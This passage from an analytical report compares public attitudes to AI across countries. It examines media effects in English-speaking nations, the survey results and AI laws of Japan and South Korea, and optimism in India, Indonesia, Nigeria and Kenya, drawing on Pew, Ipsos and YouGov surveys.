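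Older research suggests otherwise. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) summarises earlier studies that found British reporting often ignored concerns about AI and Canadian reporting relied on experts who supported it. Coverage in these countries may have become more negative after ChatGPT's release, when Americans also became more worried, or the earlier researchers may have measured something else.

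### What reading one article does

Several experiments have tested whether negative news makes people worry. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) gave some Americans a single hopeful or alarming sentence about AI, sometimes with pictures. The wording made little difference to support for developing AI, which was 58% among people who read no message, 59% among those who read the hopeful sentence and 55% among those who read the alarming one.

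Longer texts had a much bigger effect in an online experiment with about 3,000 Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about AI's benefits for health, work, safety and education. Another read an equally long article about its dangers in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. Everyone then rated AI's future effects on a seven-point scale. Compared with the control group, the hopeful article raised the average rating by 0.4 points and the alarming one lowered it by 0.8. The alarming article also increased support for federal regulation by 0.2 points, while the hopeful one had no clear effect on that support.

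The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, and the two reading groups were about a third smaller than the control group. The results therefore apply to fairly attentive readers and probably overstate the effect on someone who skims the headlines.

The tone of media coverage affects trust in AI outside the English-speaking world too. In a German experiment with 862 people, an article that emphasised progress increased trust (*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*).

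It is unknown how long such effects last. Both American experiments measured people's opinions in the same survey that showed them the message, with no later follow-up.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 15 in every 100 articles in a country switched from hopeful to alarming, which matches the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions. Ratings in the 2024 experiment were 1.2 points apart after the two articles, so if everyone read one article chosen at random, the country's average rating would fall by 0.15 × 1.2, or about 0.18 points. In the Melbourne study, the United States and India were 1.4 points apart on a seven-point scale of willingness to trust AI. The two scales measure different things, but the effect of this shift in coverage, at one article per person, looks far too small to explain a gap like that.

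The effect of news stories could build up as people read hundreds of them, or each new story could matter less once people have made up their minds. The media explanation depends heavily on which is true.

### Whether the media cause worry or reflect it

Journalists also respond to their readers. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* reports correlations above 0.9 between the share of news articles that mention AI and the number of Google searches for it, in the United States, Brazil and worldwide. News might prompt people to search, editors might pick subjects that already interest people, or a big event like the release of ChatGPT might increase both coverage and searches.

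Timing alone often can't distinguish between these possibilities. Laughlin notes that Americans' trust in AI brands began to fall after October 2025, around the time of unfavourable headlines about layoffs and chatbots' effects on mental health. But layoffs can worry people who hear about them from a friend or colleague, even if no newspaper exaggerates them.

Surveys that follow the same people over time are more useful. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that Americans' use of technology news predicted how their support for AI later changed. Those who followed such news were also more likely to mention both social progress and the danger of AI getting out of control. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, similarly found that following AI news can be associated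 with both trust and fear. But people choose their news, so those who follow technology closely may have changed their minds for other reasons.

Canada offers a natural test of the media explanation because French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians live under the same federal government but mostly follow different news. If English-language media cause worry about AI, English speakers should be more worried than French speakers with similar jobs, incomes and education. Researchers would also need to show that the two groups' news about AI differs in tone.

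The best evidence would come from a longer experiment that paid randomly chosen people to follow a more positive or more negative news outlet for several months, then asked them about AI again half a year later. Researchers who study news content could also apply one method to British, Australian, Spanish and Danish news, which is the comparison needed to interpret YouGov's results.

### Other explanations

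American news stories and statements by AI executives about job losses reach Britons, Australians and New Zealanders without translation, which could make people there more negative about AI even if British and Australian journalists are no gloomier than others. But Singaporeans can read them just as easily and are much less negative about AI. The most dramatic American warnings also don't seem to have had much more effect in English-speaking countries. In each of the nine countries YouGov surveyed, between 9% and 16% of people put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction.

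Workers' exposure to automation may help to explain why rich countries are more worried about AI than poor ones. The Economics Observatory, which summarises economic research for the public, notes that generative AI automates service tasks that are more common in developed economies. Exposure seems less able to explain why English-speaking countries are more worried than Western Europe, because Denmark is also a rich service economy, and 42% of Danes told YouGov that AI will bring more benefits than drawbacks.

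People's answers about their own jobs also count against this alternative explanation. In YouGov's survey, between 16% and 27% of workers in each country worried about AI's impact on their current job, and the English-speaking countries were spread fairly evenly through the ranking. In the Ipsos survey, only 22% of British workers thought AI was likely to replace them in their current job within five years, compared with 35% across all 32 countries. Britons are pessimistic about the national job market, which they know largely through the news, but much less so about their own work. This gap is some of the better indirect evidence for the media explanation, although people often judge their own situation more favourably than their country's on subjects unrelated to AI.

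Disputes over creative work probably contribute in Britain, where musicians and writers have campaigned against letting AI companies train on their work without permission. These disputes could help explain the large gap with Spain and Italy on creative culture. They are a weak explanation for the other gaps, because YouGov found the English-speaking countries generally more negative across all 17 areas it asked about, including healthcare and transport.

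Low trust in government fits Greece best as an explanation for worry about AI. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the lowest share of any country in Pew's 2025 survey, and nearly half were mainly concerned about AI. But Canadians and Australians usually report more trust in their governments than Italians or Spaniards do, so low trust can't explain the worry in Canada and Australia.

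## Japan and South Korea: rich democracies that break the income pattern

After adjusting for prices, South Korea is about as rich per person as Italy, and Japan about as rich as Spain. But in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, only 16% of South Koreans said AI made them more concerned than excited, the lowest share in any country, compared with 50% of Italians. Japan's share was at most about 28%, compared with 39% in Spain. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* describes richer countries as consistently more pessimistic about AI, but its chart shows South Korea among the optimistic countries.

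Japan and South Korea show that wealth alone doesn't make a public wary of AI, though two exceptions don't refute an average tendency. They break the pattern in different ways. South Koreans are excited about AI and not very nervous, although they expect it to destroy jobs. The Japanese are not very nervous either, but their excitement is only average and their trust in AI systems is among the lowest in the world, roughly as the income explanation predicts for a rich country.

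The table compares both countries with Australia, another rich democracy, where people are much more worried.

| Ipsos, online panels, Mar–Apr 2026 | Japan (%) | South Korea (%) | Australia (%) | 32-country average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 47 | 74 | 36 | 51 |
| AI products make me nervous | 31 | 40 | 67 | 50 |
| AI products have profoundly changed my daily life | 45 | 75 | 45 | 54 |
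| AI will make my country's economy better | 24 | 39 | 23 | 32 |
| AI will make the job market worse | 31 | 55 | 53 | 40 |
| AI is likely to replace my current job within five years | 36 | 40 | 23 | 35 |
| I trust AI not to discriminate | 42 | 52 | 43 | 55 |
| I trust people not to discriminate | 28 | 35 | 46 | 47 |
| AI products should have to disclose that they use AI | 68 | 84 | 84 | 80 |

### South Korea: expecting job losses without dreading AI

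In Pew's 2026 survey, South Korea and Australia tied for the highest share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years (76%), according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). South Koreans were also the most likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor (54%, followed by Australians at 52%), according to АПН. Despite these similar expectations, 53% of Australians were mainly concerned about AI, and nothing suggests that South Korean concern was close to that level.

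This is partly because someone who expects job losses but also likes the technology can choose Pew's middle answer, the most popular one in South Korea. If 76% of adults expect fewer jobs and 16% are mainly concerned, at least 60% expect job losses without being mainly concerned. This estimate is approximate because the two figures come from different years.

South Koreans also seem to expect AI to affect the economy and the job market differently. In the Ipsos survey, 55% expected AI to make the job market worse, but 20% expected it to make the economy worse and 39% expected it to improve the economy. The economy could improve while the job market worsens if companies produce more with fewer workers. Only 21% expected AI to make their own job worse.

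However, their relative calm doesn't come from thinking that they are personally safe. Ipsos found that 40% of South Korean workers thought AI was likely to replace them within five years, compared with 23% of Australian workers. *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (S&P Global, 2026) found that two thirds of South Korean internet users agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with about half in the United States. The South Korean figure is probably higher than Ipsos's mostly because "might" is a much weaker word than "likely".

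People may also see learning AI as the way to stay employed. Public First polled 1,057 South Koreans online in April 2026 and asked about the biggest route to a good job. Proficiency with AI tools came first, at 35%, ahead of work experience (11%) and formal qualifications (6%), even though South Koreans compete fiercely for university places. A worker who believes this has reason to be both excited about AI and afraid of it. But the poll doesn't show that such workers are less concerned than others, so this explanation is untested.

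It is unclear whether South Korean concern rose between Pew's two surveys. The share who were mainly excited barely changed, from 22% to 21%. АПН lists South Korea among the countries where excitement still exceeded concern, which would put concern at 20% or lower. That would be a rise of no more than about four points, which could be sampling error. TechSpot reports that Israel was the only such country, which would put South Korean concern at 21% or higher. Perhaps TechSpot counted only statistically significant leads. Ipsos found that South Korean nervousness held at 40% in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

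Greater awareness of AI doesn't explain the South Korean results well. Pew researcher Moira Fagan linked fear of job losses in rich countries to hearing more about AI, according to The News International. But in 2025, Poushter and colleagues found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Since the national figure was 22%, the group that had heard a lot must have been quite small, perhaps a fifth of adults. South Korea therefore seems to have very widespread fear of job losses without unusually high awareness of AI.

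### Japan: little nervousness and little trust

Japanese nervousness about AI is low but rising. In the Ipsos surveys, it rose from 23% in 2023 to 25% in 2024, 29% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, while excitement slipped from 51% to 47%. The net score, excitement minus nervousness, fell from +28 to +16. Japan is also one of the countries where concern has grown noticeably among young people in Pew's surveys, according to АПН.

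A habit of choosing mild answers could make Japanese respondents look calmer about AI than they are. This matters a great deal for Pew's question but less for the Ipsos one, where 55% of Japanese respondents disagreed that AI made them nervous and only 14% neither agreed nor disagreed. Even if all of that 14% were nervous, the nervous share would be 45%, still below the average of 50%.

Japanese respondents may also be reluctant to agree with statements in general. Only 68% agreed that AI products should have to disclose their use of AI, the lowest share in the survey, and it is hard to see why the Japanese would object to disclosure more than others. If this reluctance lowered agreement by the same proportion on every question, the true figure for nervousness would be about 36%. This correction is crude, but it suggests that answering habits explain only a small part of the gap between Japan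 and the average.

Trust in institutions is very low in both countries. In Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations was 37% in Japan, the lowest of 28 countries, and 41% in South Korea. The Japanese also have little trust in companies that use AI. So distrust of institutions doesn't necessarily make people nervous about AI.

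One possible reason is that people who distrust other people find machines fair by comparison. Japanese respondents were 14 points more likely to trust AI not to discriminate than to trust people not to, and South Koreans were 17 points more likely, while Australians trusted people slightly more. Respondents across the 32 countries also trusted AI more, by an average of 8 points, so the preference is common but stronger in Japan and South Korea.

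Another possible explanation for Japan's calm about AI is that many people there have had little contact with it. Only 48% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, the lowest share of the 32 countries, and fewer than half said it had changed their daily lives. Nervousness has risen as use has spread, which fits this explanation, but it also rose in most other countries after 2022. Lack of contact can't explain calm in South Korea, where 75% of people said AI had already changed their lives.

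### Does rising use in Japan build trust?

Laughlin calls Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". According to Morning Consult's tracking, the shares of people in Japan using ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's chatbot, each rose by about 15.5 points between April 2025 and April 2026. Net trust in both brands also rose, although Laughlin doesn't say by how much. Japan's net trust in ChatGPT reached +21, less than half of South Korea's +47.

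Morning Consult surveys people every day, but nothing in the report indicates that it follows the same people over time. The figures therefore can't show whether use or trust came first, or whether either caused the other. But the joint rise shows that use can spread in Japan without lowering average trust in the brands.

Net trust can also rise even if nobody changes their mind about a brand, because people with no opinion don't affect the score. Suppose 40% of people have an opinion of ChatGPT, with 30% trusting it and 10% distrusting it, for a score of +20. If publicity raises the share with an opinion to 60% and the split stays the same, the score becomes +30. Something like this probably happens when a new product spreads. In the United States, Laughlin found that people who don't use AI were about 20 points more likely to answer "don't know" about a given brand.

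The increase in use may be somewhat exaggerated as well. Morning Consult's list of Japan's fastest-growing brands includes the confectioner Meiji, up 9 points, and the drinks company Suntory, up 8. Such familiar companies probably did not gain that many new customers in one year, so the sample or the way people answered may have changed. But AI use has clearly grown. In the Japanese communications ministry's 2024–25 survey, 27% of people had used generative AI, up from 9% a year before.

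These results seem to conflict with those of Gillespie and colleagues, who found that Japanese willingness to rely on AI fell by half between 2022 and 2024. Trust may have recovered since then. People can also trust OpenAI's chatbot as a brand without wanting to depend on its answers.

### Ageing, robots, industry and culture

Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers are a popular explanation for its calm about AI, and they may help explain why the Japanese are less worried about jobs. Nearly 30% of people there are 65 or over, and employers struggle to fill jobs in care, transport and construction, so machines might look more like help than competition. Only 31% of Japanese expected AI to worsen the job market. But Italy and Greece also have some of the world's oldest populations, and about half of people there were mainly concerned about AI. Although South Korea is also ageing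 fast, fear of job losses is higher there than almost anywhere else, so labor shortages may not explain why South Koreans are so excited about AI.

The evidence about robots is more direct. Bautista and colleagues found that people in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than people in other countries with riding in driverless cars and having a robot operate on them. On average across the 29 countries, 57% were uncomfortable with driverless cars and about half with robotic surgery. The comparison may overstate how comfortable people in Japan are. Respondents rated their comfort from 0 to 10, and only scores from 0 to 3 counted as uncomfortable, so anyone who habitually picks a number near the middle would not be counted as uncomfortable.

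Even if the comfort is real, familiarity with robots may not be the cause. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, but Singapore is second, and 58% of Singaporeans told Ipsos that AI made them nervous. Germany has about as many per worker as Japan. Most people never go inside a car factory, so these figures are a poor measure of everyday familiarity. A better test would compare people who encounter robots at work, in restaurants or in hospitals with people in the same country who don't.

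National pride in technology could matter more in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make the memory chips that AI data centers need. People who expect AI to bring orders to the country's largest companies have reason to expect a better economy. But the United States has the most successful AI industry in the world and one of the most worried publics. The brands that people trust don't fit this explanation very well either. Laughlin reports that Google Search is the most trusted brand in Japan, ahead of Panasonic and Toyota, and that net trust in Gemini rose by 26 points in a year in South Korea.

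Popular culture is the weakest of these explanations. Writers often contrast friendly Japanese robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon with Hollywood's killer machines, but this explanation is conjecture without evidence that people who grew up with such stories are less worried than people who did not. When Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes in seven countries in 2007, Japanese participants weren't especially positive about robots, and Americans were the least negative. South Korea would also need a separate explanation, since Astro Boy is Japanese.

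### Two laws with different duties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion act in May 2025, and the act took full effect that September. South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI framework act in December 2024, and that act came into force on 22 January 2026.

| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| General duties of companies | Try to make use of AI, and cooperate with government measures | Tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI |
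| AI-made content | No labelling duty in the act | Companies must label it, and realistic fakes need a clear notice |
| Sensitive uses, such as medical care, hiring and loans | No special duties in the act | Manage risks, explain results where possible, keep records and provide human oversight |
| The most powerful models | No special duties in the act | Identify and reduce risks if training used at least 10²⁶ computing operations |
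| Government's role | A headquarters of all ministers, led by the prime minister, plans AI policy; the state can investigate harm and give advice | The science ministry can investigate companies and order them to correct violations |
| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |

South Korea's act also requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a representative in the country. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and even the maximum fine would be trivial for a company like Google. The act is therefore stricter than Japan's mainly because it creates enforceable duties. Companies in Japan can still face penalties under other laws, including privacy, copyright and criminal law.

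The Japanese government justified its bill mainly by saying that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many people were anxious about the technology. The expert panel whose work led to the bill cited survey results in which few Japanese people thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use. This is a clear case of a government using opinion data to justify an AI law. Yet Japanese respondents were the least nervous of any in the Ipsos survey that spring. Both results can be correct, because a person can think the rules are inadequate without feeling nervous. But if officials had chosen the Ipsos figure, they would have described a much calmer public.

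The anxiety also led to a law that promotes AI. The government treated distrust as an obstacle to adoption that planning, guidance and investigations of harm could reduce, and it feared that heavy rules would discourage companies.

South Korean lawmakers combined the same aims differently. Their act's stated purposes include protecting people's rights and dignity and making the country more competitive, and its full title includes the phrase "foundation for trust". The government wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and supporters argued that clear rules would help companies plan. Opinion polls seem to have had little influence on the act.

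### Why the laws differ in strictness

General concern about AI does not explain the difference between the two countries' laws well, since South Korea has the stricter law but a smaller share of its people were mainly concerned in Pew's 2025 survey. Opinion on specific rules fits somewhat better. Support for requiring AI products to disclose their use of AI was 16 points higher in South Korea than in Japan, and disclosure is one of the South Korean act's main requirements. But Ipsos asked this after both countries had passed their laws, and support was 85% in Britain, which has no comparable AI law.

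A scandal may have influenced South Korea's AI framework act more than general attitudes did. In the late summer of 2024, South Koreans learned that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and soldiers. The National Assembly toughened the criminal law on such images within weeks, and in December it passed the framework act, which requires labels on realistic fakes. But legislators had been working on AI bills for years, and the final act merged 19 of them, so the scandal probably sped up the law more than it shaped it. The act's special duties for high-impact uses also resemble the European Union's approach.

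Of the 264 members who took part, 260 voted in favour, so the vote gives no sign that public pressure divided the parties. It took place three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol's brief declaration of martial law had thrown the country's politics into crisis.

Japanese politicians considered a stricter AI law and then dropped it. In February 2024, a project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill with binding duties for developers of the most advanced models and possible penalties for violations. In May 2025, parliament passed an act with neither. Nervousness about AI rose slightly in Japan between the 2024 and 2025 Ipsos surveys, which should have led to a stricter bill if lawmakers were following public concern. The government's fear of falling behind in AI probably mattered more, as did Japan's long practice of steering companies through guidelines that they usually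 follow.

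## India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya: optimism, income and limited exposure

Online surveys rank India, Indonesia and Nigeria among the countries most optimistic about AI. But surveys of whole populations, which also cover Kenya, find that many people in these four countries have heard little or nothing about AI, and that the share who are mainly excited about it is close to the international average.

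The economic explanation for optimism about AI has three versions. People who have seen their living standards rise may expect new technology to help them too. People whose jobs AI can't easily do may have less to fear from it. People who know little about AI may have heard less about its risks. Some evidence supports each version, but none fits all four countries.

### How optimistic the four countries are

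Poushter and colleagues report face-to-face interviews with probability samples in all four countries.

| Pew, Jan–June 2025 (%) | India | Indonesia | Nigeria | Kenya | 25-country median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 14 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 34 |
| Have heard nothing at all | 35 | 43 | 32 | 49 | 14 |
| More excited than concerned | 16 | 14 | 20 | 17 | 16 |
| More concerned than excited | 19 | 32 | 24 | 31 | 34 |
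| No answer about excitement and concern | 26 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | 89 | 74 | 46 | 54 | 55 |

About half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about AI, roughly three to four times the share in India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya.

India and Nigeria stand out more for low concern than for high excitement, and their low concern is partly due to people who gave no answer. Among those who did answer, 26% of Indians and 30% of Nigerians were mainly concerned, still below the median of 34%. Indonesia and Kenya were both at the median.

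Online surveys give a different impression. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which uses the 2025 Ipsos results, more than 80% of Indonesians expect AI to profoundly change their lives within three to five years. Yet Pew found that only 54% of Indonesian adults had heard at least a little about AI. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* reports that 92% of Nigerians say AI matters daily, in a survey that the FII Institute, a Saudi foundation, ran in August and September 2025. A few months earlier, 61% of Nigerian adults had heard at least a little about AI. Awareness was probably growing, but it is unlikely to have risen 30 points in half a year.

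According to the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants, more than 80% of respondents in India and Nigeria use AI to simplify tasks at work. That may well be true of employees who answer internet surveys, but it can't be true of Indian adults in general, since only 46% told Pew that they had heard anything about AI.

For a survey commissioned by Google in autumn 2025, Ipsos (2026) reached Indians and Nigerians through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse the web. Neither method can reach a farmer without a smartphone. These samples probably exaggerate enthusiasm, and they miss the people with no opinion, who are a large part of the public in both countries.

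Survey answers from people with little exposure to AI can still be informative. When Gallup tested its questions, many people who knew of AI but had never used it gave reasoned answers. One Indian respondent explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data.

But some of the answers in these countries probably have little to do with AI. At least 43% of Indian adults said they trusted India to regulate AI but did not say they had heard anything about it. Pew's interviewers had read them a one-sentence definition of AI, but they were most likely expressing confidence in the Indian state. By contrast, only 46% of Nigerians trusted Nigeria to regulate AI, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. Confidence in their own government therefore can't explain the low concern about AI in both countries.

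### Rising living standards

According to the World Bank, India's inflation-adjusted output per person has roughly tripled since 2000, and Indonesia's has more than doubled. Like many Chinese people, Indians and Indonesians may therefore be optimistic because they assume that growth will bring them other work, even if AI makes some people poorer.

The best-known evidence for this version comes from the 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries. In *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, Carmichael (2025) concludes that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks", because the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be the ones that most expect it to benefit their economies.

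This is weaker support than it sounds, because Ipsos asked what AI will do to the economy, so the finding links one hopeful opinion about AI with another. That link would appear even if people's economic experience had no effect on their views. Both answers also come from the same online samples, so both would be higher if the panel overrepresented well-off city residents or if respondents tended to agree with statements.

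Economic growth does not easily explain the results of the Public First poll, which covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries in 2026. Nigeria had the highest net share of people who thought AI would make society better, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil (GZERO Media, 2026). Vietnam and India have grown very fast, but Brazil's growth has been modest, and Nigeria's output per person is lower than it was in 2014. Nigerians have since lived through two recessions and years of high inflation. In Pew's survey, too, Nigerians were the most excited of the four publics and Indonesians the least, which is nearly the reverse of what their growth rates would predict.

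Optimism about AI may depend more on what people lack than on what they have gained. GZERO Media suggests that optimism in developing countries reflects expectations that AI can drive growth and widen access to opportunities. For example, a chatbot that explains algebra is more useful to a student whose school has no mathematics teacher. In a 2026 survey of young people in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, nearly 80% expected AI to improve their education, according to Stuff, a South African technology site. The charity Restless Development ran the survey with researchers at Makerere University and the University of Cambridge. This explanation would fit Nigeria better than rising incomes do, but a survey of young people is weak evidence of what older people think.

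Researchers could test the living-standards version directly with Gallup's World Poll, which includes a question about whether people's standard of living is getting better or worse and now has questions about AI as well. If this version is right, people who answer "better" should be more hopeful about AI than others in the same country with similar incomes and education.

More than a third of Public First's respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Constantin (2026), in *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, reports that clear majorities in 11 of the poll's 15 countries put China ahead of the United States on AI capability, although China still trails on trust. Attitudes to the two countries could affect optimism about AI itself, because nearly all the leading systems come from one or the other.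 In Pew's 2025 survey, more than half of Indonesians, Nigerians and Kenyans trusted the United States to regulate AI, and more than half also trusted China. In Germany, 33% trusted the United States and 23% trusted China.

### Jobs that AI could do

Generative AI mostly does office work, which is scarcer in poorer countries, so a street trader in Lagos or a tea picker in Kericho has little reason to fear losing work to it. Cazzaniga and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024) that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries.

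Expectations about jobs in Pew's 2026 survey fit this version. TechSpot reports that across the 37 countries, a median of 46% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years, 9% expected more jobs, 13% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. The share expecting fewer jobs was much lower in poorer countries. Nigeria was the only country where more people expected AI to add jobs (27%) than to remove them (26%).

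People in richer countries were also more likely to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor. According to АПН, 46% expected this in the United States, 42% in Greece and 41% in Canada. But in every country, more people expected AI to widen the gap than to narrow it. The share who thought AI would narrow it was highest in Pakistan, at 24%, and was no more than 10% in most countries.

Within many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people are more likely to expect job losses. This is consistent with exposure mattering, since they hold most of the office jobs, but much of the gap comes from poorer people answering "not sure". Suppose 60% of graduates expect fewer jobs, 20% expect something else and 20% aren't sure, while among people with little schooling the figures are 36%, 12% and 52%. In both groups, three quarters of those with an opinion expect fewer jobs, so the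 24-point gap between them is due entirely to the difference in "not sure" answers.

Other surveys have produced results opposite to Pew's. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* reports a study in which net concern about job losses from AI was +40 in India and +36 in Indonesia, but −44 in Sweden and −42 in Denmark. Net concern was +7 in low-income economies, 0 in middle-income ones and −20 in high-income ones. People in financial difficulty were more likely to see AI as a threat to jobs.

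The surveys disagree sharply about the Philippines, for example. Filipinos were the most worried about losing jobs to AI both in that study (+61) and in the survey that Bautista and colleagues analysed. But in Pew's survey, according to TechSpot, the Philippines and Thailand stood out for the number of people who weren't sure how AI would affect jobs.

These results are compatible because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be, as well as how likely it seems. A Dane who thinks AI will probably destroy jobs can count on generous unemployment benefits, while a Filipino call-centre worker who has no idea what will happen may have no savings and a family to support. The exposure version therefore explains fairly well why people in poorer countries less often predict job losses, but it doesn't show that they are less afraid of them.

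Younger Indians and Indonesians are more likely than older people there to fear that AI will take jobs, according to The News International. This fits the explanation that people are more optimistic about AI when their jobs are less exposed to it, since younger people are the most likely to be looking for office work.

### Hearing little about the risks

Awareness of AI is higher in richer countries. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, the correlation between output per person and the share of people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. Moira Fagan therefore suggests that awareness helps explain the fear of job losses in rich countries.

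But Pew also found that in many countries, including South Korea, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to be mainly excited about it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if knowing about AI made people pessimistic.

Income and excitement about AI can be related in one direction across countries and in the opposite direction within each country. In this invented example, people in a poorer country, A, are more excited about AI than people in a richer one, B.

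| | Have heard a lot about AI | Excited, among those who have heard a lot | Excited, among everyone else | Excited, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 40% | 25% | 28% |
| Country B | 50% | 24% | 10% | 17% |

In each country, people who have heard a lot about AI are about 15 points more excited than the rest. But country B, where more people have heard a lot, is 11 points less excited overall. Something other than awareness must be lowering excitement among both groups in B, such as jobs that are more exposed to AI or more negative news.

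If half of A's people had heard a lot about AI and each group stayed as excited as before, the share of people excited in A would rise to 32.5%, further from B's. Someone who looked only at the national totals might conclude instead that A's excitement will fade as its people learn about AI. Social scientists call this mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages an ecological fallacy. The within-country figures don't prove cause and effect either, because people who have heard a lot about AI are younger and better educated, and they might be excited about any new technology.

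Across countries, awareness of AI explains very little about how people feel about it. In Pew's 2025 results, the correlation between the share who have heard a lot about AI and the share who are mainly excited is about −0.1. The correlation with the share who are mainly concerned is about 0.36, or 0.23 when people who gave no answer are excluded. With only 25 countries, correlations that small could be due to chance. Brazil and Japan show why they are so weak. Only 22% of Brazilians had heard a lot about AI and 48% were mainly concerned, while in Japan 53% had heard a lot and 28% were mainly concerned.

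People who know more about AI are more likely to expect it to cause job losses, and so are people in countries where the public is better informed. People who follow AI closely thus tend to be both more excited about it and more convinced that it will destroy jobs. Ignorance of the risks is a reasonable explanation for Nigerians' low expectations of job loss, but it doesn't explain their enthusiasm well.

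India may be an early example of what happens as awareness of AI spreads. Between 2024 and 2025, nervousness about AI rose more in India than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, according to Stanford HAI. By spring 2026, most Indian respondents were nervous, but even more were excited. More contact with AI seems to have made Indians, at least those who are online, more worried but not much less excited.

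### AI literacy and the appeal of magic

People can hear a lot about AI without understanding it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) compared 27 countries, using attitudes from an Ipsos survey, and found that people in countries with lower average AI literacy were more receptive to AI. They found the same link among individuals in six further studies, mostly of Americans. For example, students who understood less about AI were more likely to say they would use it for their assignments.

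The researchers think people who know less about AI are more receptive to it because it seems magical to them. A program that writes a poem inspires more awe in someone who thinks only humans can do that than in someone who knows that the program predicts likely words. Two results support this explanation. The link between knowing less and being more receptive was strongest for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as giving emotional support, and it reversed for tasks like analysing test results. People who knew less about AI were also more receptive even though they rated it as less capable and less ethical than others did, so they weren't simply unaware of its faults.

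The studies of individuals are stronger than the comparison of countries, which has the same weakness as the example above. Countries with low AI literacy differ from the others in income, jobs and much else. The comparison also relies on Ipsos's online samples. The Indian respondents in those samples are unusually well educated, so India's average AI literacy is a poor guide to how much they know.

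Melbourne Business School reports that people in emerging economies say they have more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, and also more trust in AI, even after adjusting for age and education. India and Nigeria are among the six countries where this pattern is strongest. If these self-ratings are accurate, trust goes with more knowledge, the opposite of what Tully and colleagues found. But people who know little about a subject often overrate themselves, and habits in answering surveys can also inflate self-ratings. Testing the AI knowledge of a probability sample of Indians and Nigerians would show whether their self-ratings are accurate.

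### Internet access, language and price

Optimism has so far done little to raise AI use in these countries to the level of rich ones. In early 2025, 48% of Kenyan adults had heard at least a little about AI. Even if all of them had used a chatbot, Kenya's rate of use would only have matched that of the United States a year later, when 49% of adults there used one despite public worry about AI.

The first limit on exposure to AI is internet access. Fewer than half of Nigerians and Kenyans used the internet in 2023, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. But people who are online haven't necessarily heard of AI, as about seven in ten Indonesians used the internet that year and 43% of Indonesian adults told Pew in 2025 that they had heard nothing about AI.

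Language is another barrier. Chatbots learn mostly from English text and tend to work less well in languages such as Hausa or Yoruba, which have far less writing online. They can also cost more to run in some languages, because companies that build services on a language model usually pay by the token, a small piece of text. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in English. Newer models have narrowed this gap considerably, especially for Hindi and other large Indian languages. Indonesians have an advantage because most share one national language with plenty of text online. Educated Nigerians and Kenyans can use English, which again favours the people online surveys already reach.

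Paid AI tools are also much less affordable in Kenya than in the United States. Pew puts annual output per person at about $2,200 in Kenya and $86,000 in the United States. A chatbot subscription at the common price of $20 a month would equal 11% of output per person in Kenya and 0.3% in the United States. Free versions exist, but people still need a phone and mobile data to use them.

AI companies have acted as if price were the main obstacle to adoption in India. In July 2025, the mobile operator Airtel began giving its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the AI search service Perplexity Pro. Within a few months, OpenAI was offering Indians a free year of its cheaper paid plan, and Google was giving its paid AI plan to customers of Airtel's rival Jio. Offers like these could help show whether price or attitude limits adoption. If Airtel customers took up AI search much faster in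 late 2025 than similar and no less optimistic people on other networks, then cost had been holding Airtel customers back.

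## The United Arab Emirates and Singapore: whether trust comes before use

Microsoft estimates that the United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest rates of AI use in the world. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put the Emirates at 70.1% of working-age people in early 2026, and *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put Singapore at 60.9% in late 2025. Both governments promoted AI for years before ChatGPT, and surveys find high trust in AI in the Emirates and high trust in the government's AI oversight in Singapore. If trust has to come before use, that order should be visible in these two countries.

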